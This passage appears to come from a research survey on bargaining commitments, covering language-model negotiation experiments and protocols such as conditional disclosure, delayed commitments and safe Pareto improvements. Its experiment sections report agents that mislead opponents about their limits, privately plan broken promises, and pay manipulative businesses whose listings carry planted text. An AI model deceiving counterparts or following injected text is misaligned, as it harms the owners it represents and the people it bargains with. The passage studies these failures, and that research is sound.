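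| What the agents do | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A insists on 67 and B on 50, and they fight | 0 | 0 |
| The same demands, with limited destruction | 33 | 17 |
| A insists on 67, and B refuses about one time in four | 50 | 25 |
| B insists on 50, and A refuses about one time in three | 33 | 33 |
| Both accept the Nash solution | 50 | 50 |
| Both accept the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 67 | 33 |

Limited destruction still wastes half of the hours here, because the demands overlap by 17 points instead of 2. It also leaves the modest side worse off than the greedy one. If one side asks for 49 per cent and the other for 70, the greedy side ends up with 32, so it has reason to regret its demand, but the modest side ends up with 11. The rule works well only if both sides already have nearly the same idea of a fair share, which Kokotajlo's two agents did not. Other proposals try to make the clash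 less damaging, or to give both sides time to withdraw before their commitments take effect.

Two later notes weaken the post's claims. The first, added on 13 April 2025, says that the plan depends on neither side accidentally imagining the other accurately enough to receive its threats, and gives it a 75 per cent chance of working. The second, added three days later, reports a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent that has bound itself to refuse greedy demands might want to make an exception for an opponent that bound itself before it could have known about the exception. Giving in to that opponent avoids a damaging fight, and can't encourage others to do the same, since the exception covers only opponents that did not know about it. But if many agents reasoned this way, those that rushed to commit before learning about the others would win after all. The post therefore no longer claims that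 agents can easily escape the race by refusing to look, and maintains only that a small overlap between their demands need not end in disaster.

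## Bargaining tests with language-model agents

Researchers can watch today's language models bargain, though nobody can yet test a commitment race between programs that rewrite themselves. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An agent built on one can also act, for instance by making an offer or paying for an order.

### Taking the first offer that arrives

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft Research, where some agents shop for customers and others represent businesses. A customer's agent searches for, say, a restaurant with crispy flautas and live music, exchanges messages with businesses, receives proposals with prices and pays for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

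Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely accepting the third. They put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, though it was sometimes smaller. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hired contractors, for example, it accepted the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5.

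The order of the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its position in the list. These models could apparently compare options that arrived together, but did not wait to see the rest when options arrived one at a time.

In the demand game, player A wins because A's demand leaves B with nothing better to choose. A business that answers first wins because the customer's agent tends to take the first proposal, even though it would have had more offers if it had waited. If the proposals were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first, so the percentages alone do not show how much this habit hurts customers. But when agents had 100 search results to choose from instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by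 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early, poor proposal. A market could guard against this by holding all proposals until a deadline, which would close the customer's inbound channel for a few minutes.

Later studies also find that the first option or offer has a strong influence. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shopping agents strongly favour the option they see first. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the opening offer in a market influenced agents on the opposite side, although they had not yet made an offer and were free to ignore it. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that sellers who opened with a higher price generally sold for more, and that prices were lower when the buyer opened. An agent may therefore do better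 if it chooses its opening figure before reading the other side's.

Training can make an agent less likely to pursue a buyer just because of a high opening bid. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent facing three buyers who opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. The untrained agent pursued the highest bidder, who could pay up to $25.40, and never approached one who could pay $40.11. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, the agent quoted $34.99 to all three buyers and watched how they responded before choosing one.

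### A competition between sets of instructions

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT-led competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. Each agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a lease and a job, in about 120,000 negotiations overall.

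The researchers rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. About 68 per cent of the negotiations over the chair ended in a deal. The published regression implies a rate of about 55 per cent for an agent with a warmth score of 0 and 73 per cent for one with a score of 100. Dominance made no significant difference to the rate.

In the negotiations over several issues, the warmest agents gave away about 60 more points per deal, out of 1,800, than the coldest. But they made more deals, so they still earned about 260 points more when failed negotiations were counted. Dominant agents earned up to 40 points more per deal. In this competition, failing to agree was therefore a greater risk than agreeing on poor terms.

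One entrant told their agent to issue ultimatums and to bluff if needed. But the agents could not bind themselves, so an opponent had no more reason to believe an ultimatum than Schelling's seller has to believe a buyer who merely says he will pay no more than $16,000.

### Knowing the other side's limit

In December 2025, about seventy people at Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell belongings on their behalf. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. A buyer's agent needs the highest price the buyer would pay, but a seller's agent that obtained this figure could use it to set the asking price.

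Models do not always exploit this knowledge. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain over cheap groceries, 320 times each, with the same model on both sides. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. In some trials one side knew the other's limit, while the other side knew only the range in which its opponent's limit lay. Theory predicts that the informed side will get most of the gain, but the uninformed side did:

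| Model | Buyer's share when only the buyer is uninformed | Seller's share when only the seller is uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed side set an ambitious price and the informed side conceded towards it, much as Siegel and Fouraker suggested for their human sellers in 1960. According to GPT-5.2, which the researchers also used to judge the conversations, informed agents usually misled their opponents about their own limits, but they gained little by it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly reports that its agents often worked out early what the other side wanted but did not consistently use this to get better terms.

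The uninformed agents did not choose to be uninformed, and they knew the other side's demand but not its limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent would gain by refusing to look at a demand. The advantage may also disappear with training. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to earn more, the agents became stronger bargainers and less honest. Training both sides together favoured sellers and reduced the total gain.

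Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models and found that the effect of information depended on the model. In one game, a buyer and a seller exchange up to six messages about a price. An even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36 and no deal scores 0. Telling both sides each other's exact limits, instead of only whether a profitable deal existed, raised the average score from 0.71 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol. It lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.57 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.71 to 0.17 for Grok 4.7.

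In one auction test with Claude Opus 5.5 agents, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price and could not revise it. The agents achieved 94.6 per cent of the maximum gains when everyone was told only the order of all the values and costs, but 64.1 per cent when everyone was told the exact figures. Suppose an item costs the seller $40 and is worth $80 to the buyer. A buyer who knows the cost may bid $45, while a seller who knows the value asks for $75, so they fail to trade. As in the demand game, each side makes a binding demand without seeing the other's, and here knowing the other's limit tempts each side to ask for too much.

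Owners therefore have reason to keep their limits private, but telling an agent to do so may not be enough. *MAGPIE* (2025) measured the share of private information that agents revealed in negotiations. Listing what they must not disclose and threatening penalties reduced that share by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with leaving them to infer what was private. In a test from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent has to sell a Honda for $15,000 while hiding that its owner would take $12,000, and the buyer begins by asking for the lowest price. The owner could instead give the agent a fixed instruction, like those of Schelling's directors, to accept nothing below $14,000, without mentioning the $12,000. The agent could not then reveal the lower figure, but the owner might lose a sale at $13,000.

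### Promises, contracts and published programs

A bargainer who stops listening has to let the other side know, but the other side may not be able to rely on an agent's announcement. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three leading models play six games over ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, agents had already planned more than 90 per cent of their broken promises in private. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its promises in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting differences in earnings appeared immediately and lasted all ten rounds.

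Other experiments provide firmer commitments, but usually both sides must agree to them. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents negotiate their own enforceable contracts, and they perform poorly when their positions are unequal. The agents in *CoopEval* (2026) propose contracts and vote on which one to adopt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) comes closer to a one-sided commitment. Before deciding, a model reads either that the other party has stated an intention or that the other party has signed a legally binding covenant, with damages for breaking it. Comparing the two cases could show whether models distinguish a credible commitment from a statement of intent, but the researchers supply the commitment, so no agent has to decide whether to make one.

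Agents can also publish their decision rules. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each model submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. The models wrote programs that analysed and adapted to their opponent's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) formally proves what happens when eight such programs meet. One of them, CooperateBot, cooperates whatever its opponent's code contains, so it is in effect committed to ignoring information it could read. The paper analyses which programs players would choose in equilibrium, but does not test how models bargain.

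### How models respond to threats

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens the person an agent represents. In one, a fraudulent company will spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in as readily to pointless threats as to real ones. One pointless threat was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to make responses more varied and discourage models from yielding to pointless threats, so the rates at which models gave in after that partly reflect the new wording.

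The main experiment tested a surrogate goal, an extra goal that gives opponents something harmless to threaten. If an agent minds an opponent burning $100 as much as spending $100 on rumours, the opponent can threaten to burn the money, and nobody suffers if he carries out the threat. For this to work, the agent has to react to both threats in the same way. Training on examples achieved this much better than instructions alone. So did a procedure in which the model recognized the substitute threat, translated it into the ordinary one and answered that in a separate step. The models dated from 2023, and the researchers did the training in April 2024.

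### Two reasons not to read a message

An agent may have reason to avoid reading a message because it would understand the message. An agent that gives in to a binding demand for 80 of 100 points is working properly, and its owner would do the same. As in the demand game, refusing to read helps only if the other side knows about the refusal before making its demand.

An agent may also need to avoid a message because the text could divert it from its owner's instructions, even if the sender makes no threat and could not carry one out. In Microsoft's market, some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent all their payments to the manipulative business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted. In the MIT competition, the agent that claimed the most value for itself used its messages to make opponents reveal their positions. Reading incoming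 messages can thus lead an agent to disclose private information in its replies. The tactic counted against the winning agent in the final ranking, which included opponents' ratings of their dealings with each agent, because its ratings were among the worst in the competition.

Refusing to read manipulative text protects an agent even if the sender never learns of the refusal. The agent can still receive offers, because a separate program could pass on only the price and delivery date. This filtering would not protect it from a demand for 80, which is just as effective as a bare number. A binding rule never to accept less than 50 protects the agent from that demand, but manipulative text could still make it reveal a secret.

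A pointless threat that succeeds is harder to classify, because the agent gives in even though the threat does not make giving in its best reply. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned from its training text that people usually yield to sentences of this form. Better judgement would solve that problem without closing the channel.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

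No published experiment appears to have let a language-model agent decide whether to read the other side's demand. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes Chicken and the demand game with 100 tokens, but the players choose simultaneously, so neither can see the other's demand before choosing. In a multiple-choice question from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Alice is about to play a game with transparent boxes against a demon that predicts her choice, and the model must choose whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. This tests whether the model can identify a reason not to look, but no opponent responds to its answer.

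The Copenhagen experiment provides most of a suitable design. Two agents could play its observed version, in which A learns beforehand whether B will look at A's demand, its hidden version, in which A does not learn this, and the version in which B always looks. The software, not B, should tell A what B decided, because agents' announcements are unreliable. If B decides not to look, the software should also keep the demand out of B's input so that B cannot change its mind.

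The main result would be the difference between the refusal rates in the observed and hidden versions, which were 71 and 18 per cent for people. An agent that reads everything out of habit would refuse in neither version, and one that distrusts all messages would refuse in both. If the true rates were 50 and 30 per cent, about 93 independent games in each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. But 93 runs of one prompt only show how a model responds to that prompt, so researchers would need to vary the wording, the total and the story, especially as a model's training data may describe the original experiment. They should also compare agents that remember earlier rounds with agents that do not, because people needed practice before most of them refused.

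Researchers could improve on the original in two ways. First, the software could block the demand at random in some games and tell A, instead of always letting B choose. This would measure how much B benefits from being unreachable in itself. Second, A could send only a number in some games and a number with free text in others. This would show whether B is guarding against manipulation, in which case it would refuse text but accept numbers, or against the demand, in which case it would refuse even a bare number, but only when A will know.

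### How long the results will last

Results for one model may not hold for another, even from the same developer. In Erdogan and colleagues' trading game, telling agents how much each good was worth to the other side, instead of only which good it preferred, reduced GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent of the maximum but raised GPT-6 Luna's from 68.9 to 79.0 per cent. The percentages from Microsoft's market and the MIT competition describe older models and are best read as records of 2025. Instructions also matter, since the agents in the MIT competition all used the same model and differed in their instructions.

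A tendency that recurs across models is more likely to last. Every model in Microsoft's market favoured the first proposal, and studies from 2026 still find that models give extra weight to early offers and options, but developers can train a model to compare offers if customers complain. The uninformed side's advantage seems less likely to last, because rewarding an agent for profit also rewards it for using what it knows about its opponent.

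Models may also become harder to manipulate through text, although manipulators can adapt their methods to each new model. The other reason for closing the channel would remain even if models reasoned better. An agent that reads a binding demand for 80 can still gain only 20 by agreeing, and a more capable agent is less likely to overlook that.

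## Agreements and protocols that let both sides keep listening

Blocking incoming messages also shuts out useful ones, so several researchers have looked for ways to let both sides keep listening without being worse off for it. The parties could make disclosure conditional, delay when commitments become binding, agree on a milder outcome if they clash, or make a deal before either knows which will be stronger. These ideas are still mostly theoretical, and each depends on something that today's bargainers usually lack.

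### Telling a secret only to someone who cannot misuse it

A bargainer may keep a secret because the other side would exploit it, even when sharing it would prevent a fight. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies conditional commitments, in which an agent can make both its actions and its disclosures depend on what the other party commits to or reveals.

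In one of their examples, country A offers country B a share of a disputed territory, and B either accepts or goes to war. A does not know whether B's army is strong or weak. B also has a weak point in one of two places, and A will not risk a sneak attack on it without knowing where it is. Inspectors sent to assess B's army would also learn the location. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives formulas for this example, which we can fill in with invented figures.

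Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each country and a war costs each of them 10. B would win 60 per cent of the time with a strong army and 30 per cent with a weak one, so fighting is worth 50 to a strong B and 20 to a weak B. A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is strong. If A offers 50, B accepts either way and A keeps 50. If A offers 20, it keeps 80 when B is weak and gets 30 from a war when B is strong, for an average of 60. A therefore offers 20, and a strong B fights.

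The war wastes 20, which the two countries could have shared if A had known about B's army. But B can't just announce that it is strong, because a weak B would make the same announcement. A strong B also doesn't want to let the inspectors in, because A would then raise its offer to 50, which is no better for B than fighting, and would attack the weak point as well. If the attack reduced B's payoff by 15, B would end up with 35.

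With conditional disclosure, B admits the inspectors only if A has already committed itself never to attack the weak point, and to offer 60 if the army is strong and 20 if it is weak. A strong B then gets 60 instead of 50, and a weak B still gets 20. A averages 64 instead of 60. B can safely let A learn the secret because A has already committed itself.

B needs this arrangement only because it can't prove its strength without also exposing its weak point. If it could, a strong B would do so, and A would take a refusal as a sign of weakness.

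### What the folk theorem establishes

DiGiovanni and Clifton's main result is a folk theorem, a description of all the outcomes that self-interested players can sustain in equilibrium. These are exactly the achievable outcomes in which each player expects, based on what he privately knows, at least as much as he could get if the others punished him as hard as they could without revealing their private information to him.

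The qualifying outcomes include efficient ones, in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Ordinary bargaining with private information often cannot achieve these. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own limit, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can generally ensure that they trade whenever both could gain. Each is tempted to misstate his limit to get a better price. Verified disclosure removes this temptation because a player who wants the deal has to show his real limit.

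If each side will disclose only when the other does, both may wait forever. The theorem avoids this circularity by having each player submit a commitment device that checks whether the other player's device is one particular, known device. If it is, both disclose and carry out the deal; otherwise it punishes the other player. Neither device has to predict what the other will do. But such a device would also punish one that behaves identically but has different code.

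DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a more flexible program, based on a 2019 design by Caspar Oesterheld. In Oesterheld's version, each program cooperates outright with some small probability. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies that action. The simulated program may in turn run its own simulation of the first, and so on. If the probability of cooperating outright is 1 per cent, the simulations go about 100 levels deep on average before a program cooperates outright, and every program above it then copies that cooperation.

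In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, cooperating means disclosing one's information and carrying out one's part of the deal. The programs share a random signal, so they all take the unconditional step at the same time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that only groups of three or more players need this coordination. The signal also hides how deep in the chain a program is. Otherwise, a program could detect that it was in a simulation, cooperate there, and cheat in the real game.

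The occasional unconditional step lets a cheat gain something. If its probability is *ε* and the highest payoff in the game is *u*, cheating can gain at most *u*(1/(1 − *ε*)² − 1) on average. This limit is about 2 per cent of the highest payoff when *ε* is 1 per cent, and about 11 per cent when *ε* is 5 per cent. A smaller *ε* lowers the limit but makes the chain of simulations longer.

### Can the parties read each other's commitments?

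The main objection is that the scheme requires far more transparency than people or AI systems now have, as DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge. B must be able to check that the program A disclosed actually controls what A does. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different parties' commitments may be incompatible. Neural networks make checking harder, because a commitment may be spread across a huge number of parameters that an agent from another developer cannot interpret.

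Agents that show their code can also give away the secret they were trying to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only what the commitments allowed. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton regard this as an ideal standard for agents without a trusted third party, though both sides would still have to trust the box.

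The folk theorem also doesn't determine which deal the parties will choose. Conditional commitments remove the obstacle that secrets create, but the parties must still agree on how to divide the gain from a deal. In the example, any offer between 50 and 70 to a strong B is better than war for both countries. If B will disclose only in return for 65 and A will commit only to 55, they are no better off than they were without conditional commitments.

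### Commitments that can still be withdrawn

Two parties may also clash because neither heard about the other's commitment in time. *Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races*, a forum post mentored by Clifton in a training programme for AI safety researchers, proposes a compulsory delay before any commitment takes effect. During the delay, each side can see what the other has published and decide whether to go ahead. The name refers to the game of Chicken. Under the protocol, a steering wheel that a driver threw out of the window would come back to him once, and he could catch it.

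The parties publish their commitments through a shared system, such as the Ethereum blockchain or an international body, that records when each one was published. A commitment becomes final after a fixed period. Before that deadline, the party that made it files a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw it, and opens the decision after the deadline. The sealed decision can depend on another party's decision only if the other party's deadline is earlier. Therefore, only the party that published second can respond to the other's decision.

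The post illustrates this with two drivers, Alice and Bob, whose cars will collide in three minutes. If only one swerves, that driver gets −20 and the other gets 10. If neither swerves, each gets −100. The delay is one minute.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice commits herself to keep going |
| 0:02 | Bob, who has not yet seen this, makes the same commitment |
| 0:53 | Bob files a sealed decision to withdraw unless Alice withdraws |
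| 0:55 | Alice files a sealed decision to confirm |
| 1:01 and 1:02 | Alice's deadline passes, then Bob's |
| 1:04 to 1:07 | Both open their decisions, so Alice is bound to keep going and Bob is free to swerve |

Without the delay, both would already have bound themselves to crash by 0:02. Bob can't frighten Alice by deciding to confirm his commitment whatever she does, because she can't see his sealed decision. If she confirms, his conditional decision gets him −20 instead of −100, and if she withdraws, he gets 10 either way.

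### The race over the deadline

A delay could easily create a new race. If Alice and Bob could end their delays early, they would compete to do so first, so the protocol fixes the length of the delay. They might also compete to file their sealed decisions first. If Alice filed two seconds after publishing, she would have had almost no time to reconsider, so Bob would guess that she had confirmed. Accepting sealed decisions only after part of the delay has passed would prevent this.

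Alice could also try to bind herself early by showing Bob her decision before the deadline. The protocol deters this by letting anyone who knows a decision in advance cancel the commitment, so Bob would cancel hers. But the post leaves a loophole open. Alice could announce publicly that she will confirm, then authorise a reliable agent to seal and file the decision for her. Bob would believe the announcement but could not cancel, because he would not know the code that proves it.

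The delay can also leave time for a better deal. Suppose Bob offers to stop his car, admit publicly that Alice is the braver driver and pay her 1 if she stops too. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would get −1 instead of −20. Another rule lets her make her withdrawal depend on Bob's later promise, if he allows it. She may reject the offer in the hope of a better one, and if she does so at the last moment, they may run out of time. The post therefore suggests a cut-off for new offers shortly before the deadline.

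The most serious objection, from one reader, was that a commitment one can withdraw is not really a commitment, so if Alice is first, she would do better to bind herself irrevocably elsewhere. Another reader replied that she loses nothing by using the protocol, because her commitment still becomes final before Bob's, and he then has every reason to give way.

This reply is right only if Bob also stays within the protocol. While Alice waits for her deadline, he could bind himself outside it and force her to swerve. Suppose binding herself outside the protocol lowers Alice's payoff by 2, and there is a chance *s* that Bob will bind himself outside it while she waits. Using the protocol is then worth 10 − 30*s* to her, and leaving it is worth 8, ignoring the risk that both leave at once. She should leave if *s* is above 1/15, and if Bob reasons in the same way, *s* will be high.

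The protocol therefore has to be much easier to use or more credible than the alternatives. Its members could penalize anyone who commits elsewhere, but this would be easier with a contract than with a public promise that stakes someone's reputation. Even then, the driver who publishes first wins, so the protocol prevents the crash, but drivers still race to publish first.

### Making a clash less harmful

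The boomerang protocol works because Bob backs down, and some agents may refuse to join a scheme that requires them to back down. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization, discusses two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource before either AI can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two demands clash, but an opponent that knew about the promise could exploit it by demanding more.

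Another approach leaves the demands alone and makes the clash less damaging. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off than their original way of bargaining would have, whatever its outcome. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would. With the figures used above, a strong B would average 60 instead of 50, and A would average 40 instead of 30. Neither gives up its claim, and both avoid the damage of fighting. The surrogate goals that researchers have tested on language models are another example, because they redirect an opponent's threat towards something harmless.

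*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when self-interested parties would agree to such a change. In the paper's example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting, which takes place only if they name the same slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Without a meeting, both owners get nothing.

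Letting each assistant submit a program that can read the other's doesn't by itself prevent a clash. Each may submit a program that never yields because it expects the other to give way, and if both do, they will fail to agree.

The solution is to add a second step, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call renegotiation. The programs first work out what their usual demands would lead to. If the demands clash, each program proposes a fallback, such as slot 3. If the proposals match, they take the fallback. Otherwise they carry out their usual demands. An assistant that insists on its favourite slot, and puts the chance of the other giving way at 60 per cent, has an expected payoff of 1.8 without the fallback and 2.2 with it.

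### Conditions for agreeing to a fallback

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player will always be willing to use some form of renegotiation. The players must submit their programs at the same time, and the programs must be able to read each other accurately. Each player must be sure that nobody will punish him for being willing to renegotiate. If the programs fail to agree on a fallback, the other side must treat his program exactly as it would have treated his original one. He must also prefer to include renegotiation when it doesn't change his expected earnings. He does not have to share the other side's idea of a fair deal or know what it will demand.

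The parties still have to choose a fallback, and they could disagree about that too. If meetings could be divided between slots, each assistant would want a fallback closer to its own favourite. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable fallbacks, and this set may depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks a fallback that is in both.

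This method guarantees each side at least the value of its least favourite efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2 and mixtures of them. Each side's least favourite of these is worth 1 to it, so each is guaranteed at least 1, which is also what it would get from slot 3.

Offering a fallback at this level is safe because the opponent gets no more from it than from giving in completely, so it gains nothing by provoking a clash. The proof also assumes that adding such a fallback does not lead the opponent to withdraw options it would otherwise have accepted. Finally, it assumes that the rule for choosing never leaves anyone worse off when the sides add options that everyone likes at least as much as the current choice.

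The value of this guarantee depends on how bad a clash would be. When two players divide 100 points, each player's least favourite efficient outcome is to get nothing, which is also what they get in an impasse, so the guarantee adds nothing. But in the crisis between two states described at the start, a state loses 1 by giving in, and each state loses 5 in a war. If the states could find suitable fallbacks, the guarantee would limit each one's loss to 1. It protects the parties from an outcome worse than surrender but doesn't ensure a good deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that self-interested players may do no better than this.

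### Bigger demands and missed opportunities

A safe Pareto improvement is safe only if the parties make the same demands as before. In the earlier example, demanding 80 points was better than compromising for 50 only if more than 62.5 per cent of opponents would give in. If both sides have agreed to a fallback worth 20 each, the threshold drops to 50 per cent. An agent that expects 55 per cent of opponents to give in will stop compromising because of the fallback. Two such agents would clash and get 20 each, when they could have had 50 each.

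An agent may refuse to take part if doing so would encourage its opponent to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open problem in its April 2026 research agenda and considers two tests that the opponent might have to pass. The weaker test requires the opponent to make the same demand whether or not the agent takes part. The stronger test also requires that the demand not depend on what the opponent expected the agent to do. Nobody yet knows which test the parties would insist on, or exactly how to define it.

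The agenda also questions some of the assumptions in the 2024 proof. An agent that rejects renegotiation might bargain harder against those that accept it, so accepting could be a disadvantage after all. Agents might be unable to verify what an opponent would have demanded in other circumstances. If one side moves first, the other may be too late to agree on a fallback. The guarantee itself may also be flawed, because an opponent that can count on a fallback has little to lose by being more aggressive about which fallback is chosen. The Center thinks making the offer conditional would fix this, but has not confirmed it formally.

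An agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment. An agent that already cares about the harmless substitute has a reason to avoid provoking threats against it. If the agent sets its demands first, knowing that opponents will later threaten only the substitute, it has less reason to keep those demands moderate.

The Center expects capable AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers will accidentally rule these out. A developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a war cut it off from all humans. The developer could allow an exception for that case, but would have to think of it in time. The Center's researchers have the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas.

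### Insurance while nobody knows who will need it

Some agreements have to be made early because they depend on both sides being ignorant. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes this argument about the period before a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI would rapidly improve itself and transform the economy.

In its simplest example, A and B face two equally likely futures. In one, A has 100 units of resources and B has 25, and in the other it is the reverse. Both dislike risk, so they value resources at their square root. Without an agreement, each has an expected value of 7.5, the same as from a guaranteed 56.25 units. If they agree in advance to share equally, each gets 62.5 units in either future, worth about 7.9, so both expect to do better even though their combined resources are the same.

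Once they know which future has arrived, one of them has 100 units and no reason to give any away. The deal also fails if only one of them can find out early. If A could secretly look ahead, A would sign only when A was going to have 25 units, and B would realize this and refuse. Both gain from not knowing which future will arrive, as long as each can trust that the other doesn't know either. This differs from the Copenhagen game, where B gained by not knowing something that A knew.

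Forethought's main concern is a contest between great powers. Suppose the United States and China both expect that one of them will gain a decisive advantage through AI and end up with 10,000 units of resources, while the other has 1. Suppose too that each values a tenfold increase equally, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, the contest is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units, so they would both much rather have 5,000 each. The gain available from a deal shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer:

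| Chance that the United States wins | Least it would accept | Least China would accept | Left over to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Waiting reduces the expected gain even if the odds are already uneven. Suppose the United States has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and by next year its chance will be either 80 or 100 per cent, with equal probability. The two sides would have 8,409 units left to share at 80 per cent and none at 100 per cent. The average is about 4,200, compared with 6,016 now. The United States might still hold out for better terms, but China could compensate it by offering a larger share now.

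These gains depend on how much the powers dislike risk. A government that valued every extra unit equally would find a 50% chance of 10,000 units about as good as a certain 5,000, so it would have no reason to make a deal unless the contest itself was costly. Forethought also considers deals between people with different attitudes to risk. For example, someone who does not mind risk could insure someone who does, in return for a larger share if future wealth turns out to be vast.

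### The case for waiting

An early deal must hold even if one side later learns that it no longer needs the deal. A power that is sure it can take everything has a strong reason to break its promise, and no higher authority can stop it. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace and watch each other closely, or jointly build AI systems to enforce the agreement. Each could also hand some decisions to an AI that is bound to retaliate against violations. This resembles the Soviet Perimeter system, except that the AI could make its response proportionate to the violation. All of these arrangements require reliable inspection, but a power might be able to build up a decisive advantage in secret.

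A shorter agreement would be easier to accept, but it might expire just when it was most needed. If the United States had become far stronger by then, the new terms would reflect that. Both powers might also compete for the best position before the renewal. Private deals face a different problem, because courts often won't enforce promises to hand over income from a source that doesn't exist yet.

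The main argument for waiting is that people understand too little now to make such large and lasting decisions. Someone who commits early might later realize that he misunderstood what he was giving up. That would be a reason to regret the agreement, whereas paying to insure a house that never burns down is no reason to regret the policy. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Many people who were struggling with inflation and knew little about shares sold their vouchers for almost nothing, and a few insiders became enormously rich.

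The strength of this argument depends on how much the deal would gain. In the example with 100 and 25 units, sharing gives each side 6.25 extra units, so a fairly small risk of a serious mistake could outweigh that gain. For the two great powers, sharing at even odds gives each 4,900 extra units, and they could lose nearly all of that gain by waiting.

Forethought suggests letting people cancel deals that a later, wiser judge finds they misjudged at the time, but this protection could easily undo the insurance. The boomerang protocol can let Bob withdraw once he learns about Alice's commitment because his withdrawal prevents a crash. But if the loser of a bet or the winner of a contest can withdraw once the result is known, the deal isn't binding. The judge would have to cancel deals for poor reasoning but never for bad luck, and the losing side will always claim that it reasoned poorly.

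Another safeguard is to limit how much anyone can stake, for example to 10 per cent of their future resources. Forethought proposes this for individuals, but under the same limit the two great powers would still get almost 60 per cent of the gain from an equal split. The winner would keep 9,000 units and give 1,000 to the loser, who would otherwise have 1. At even odds, this is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 without a deal and 5,000 with an equal split.
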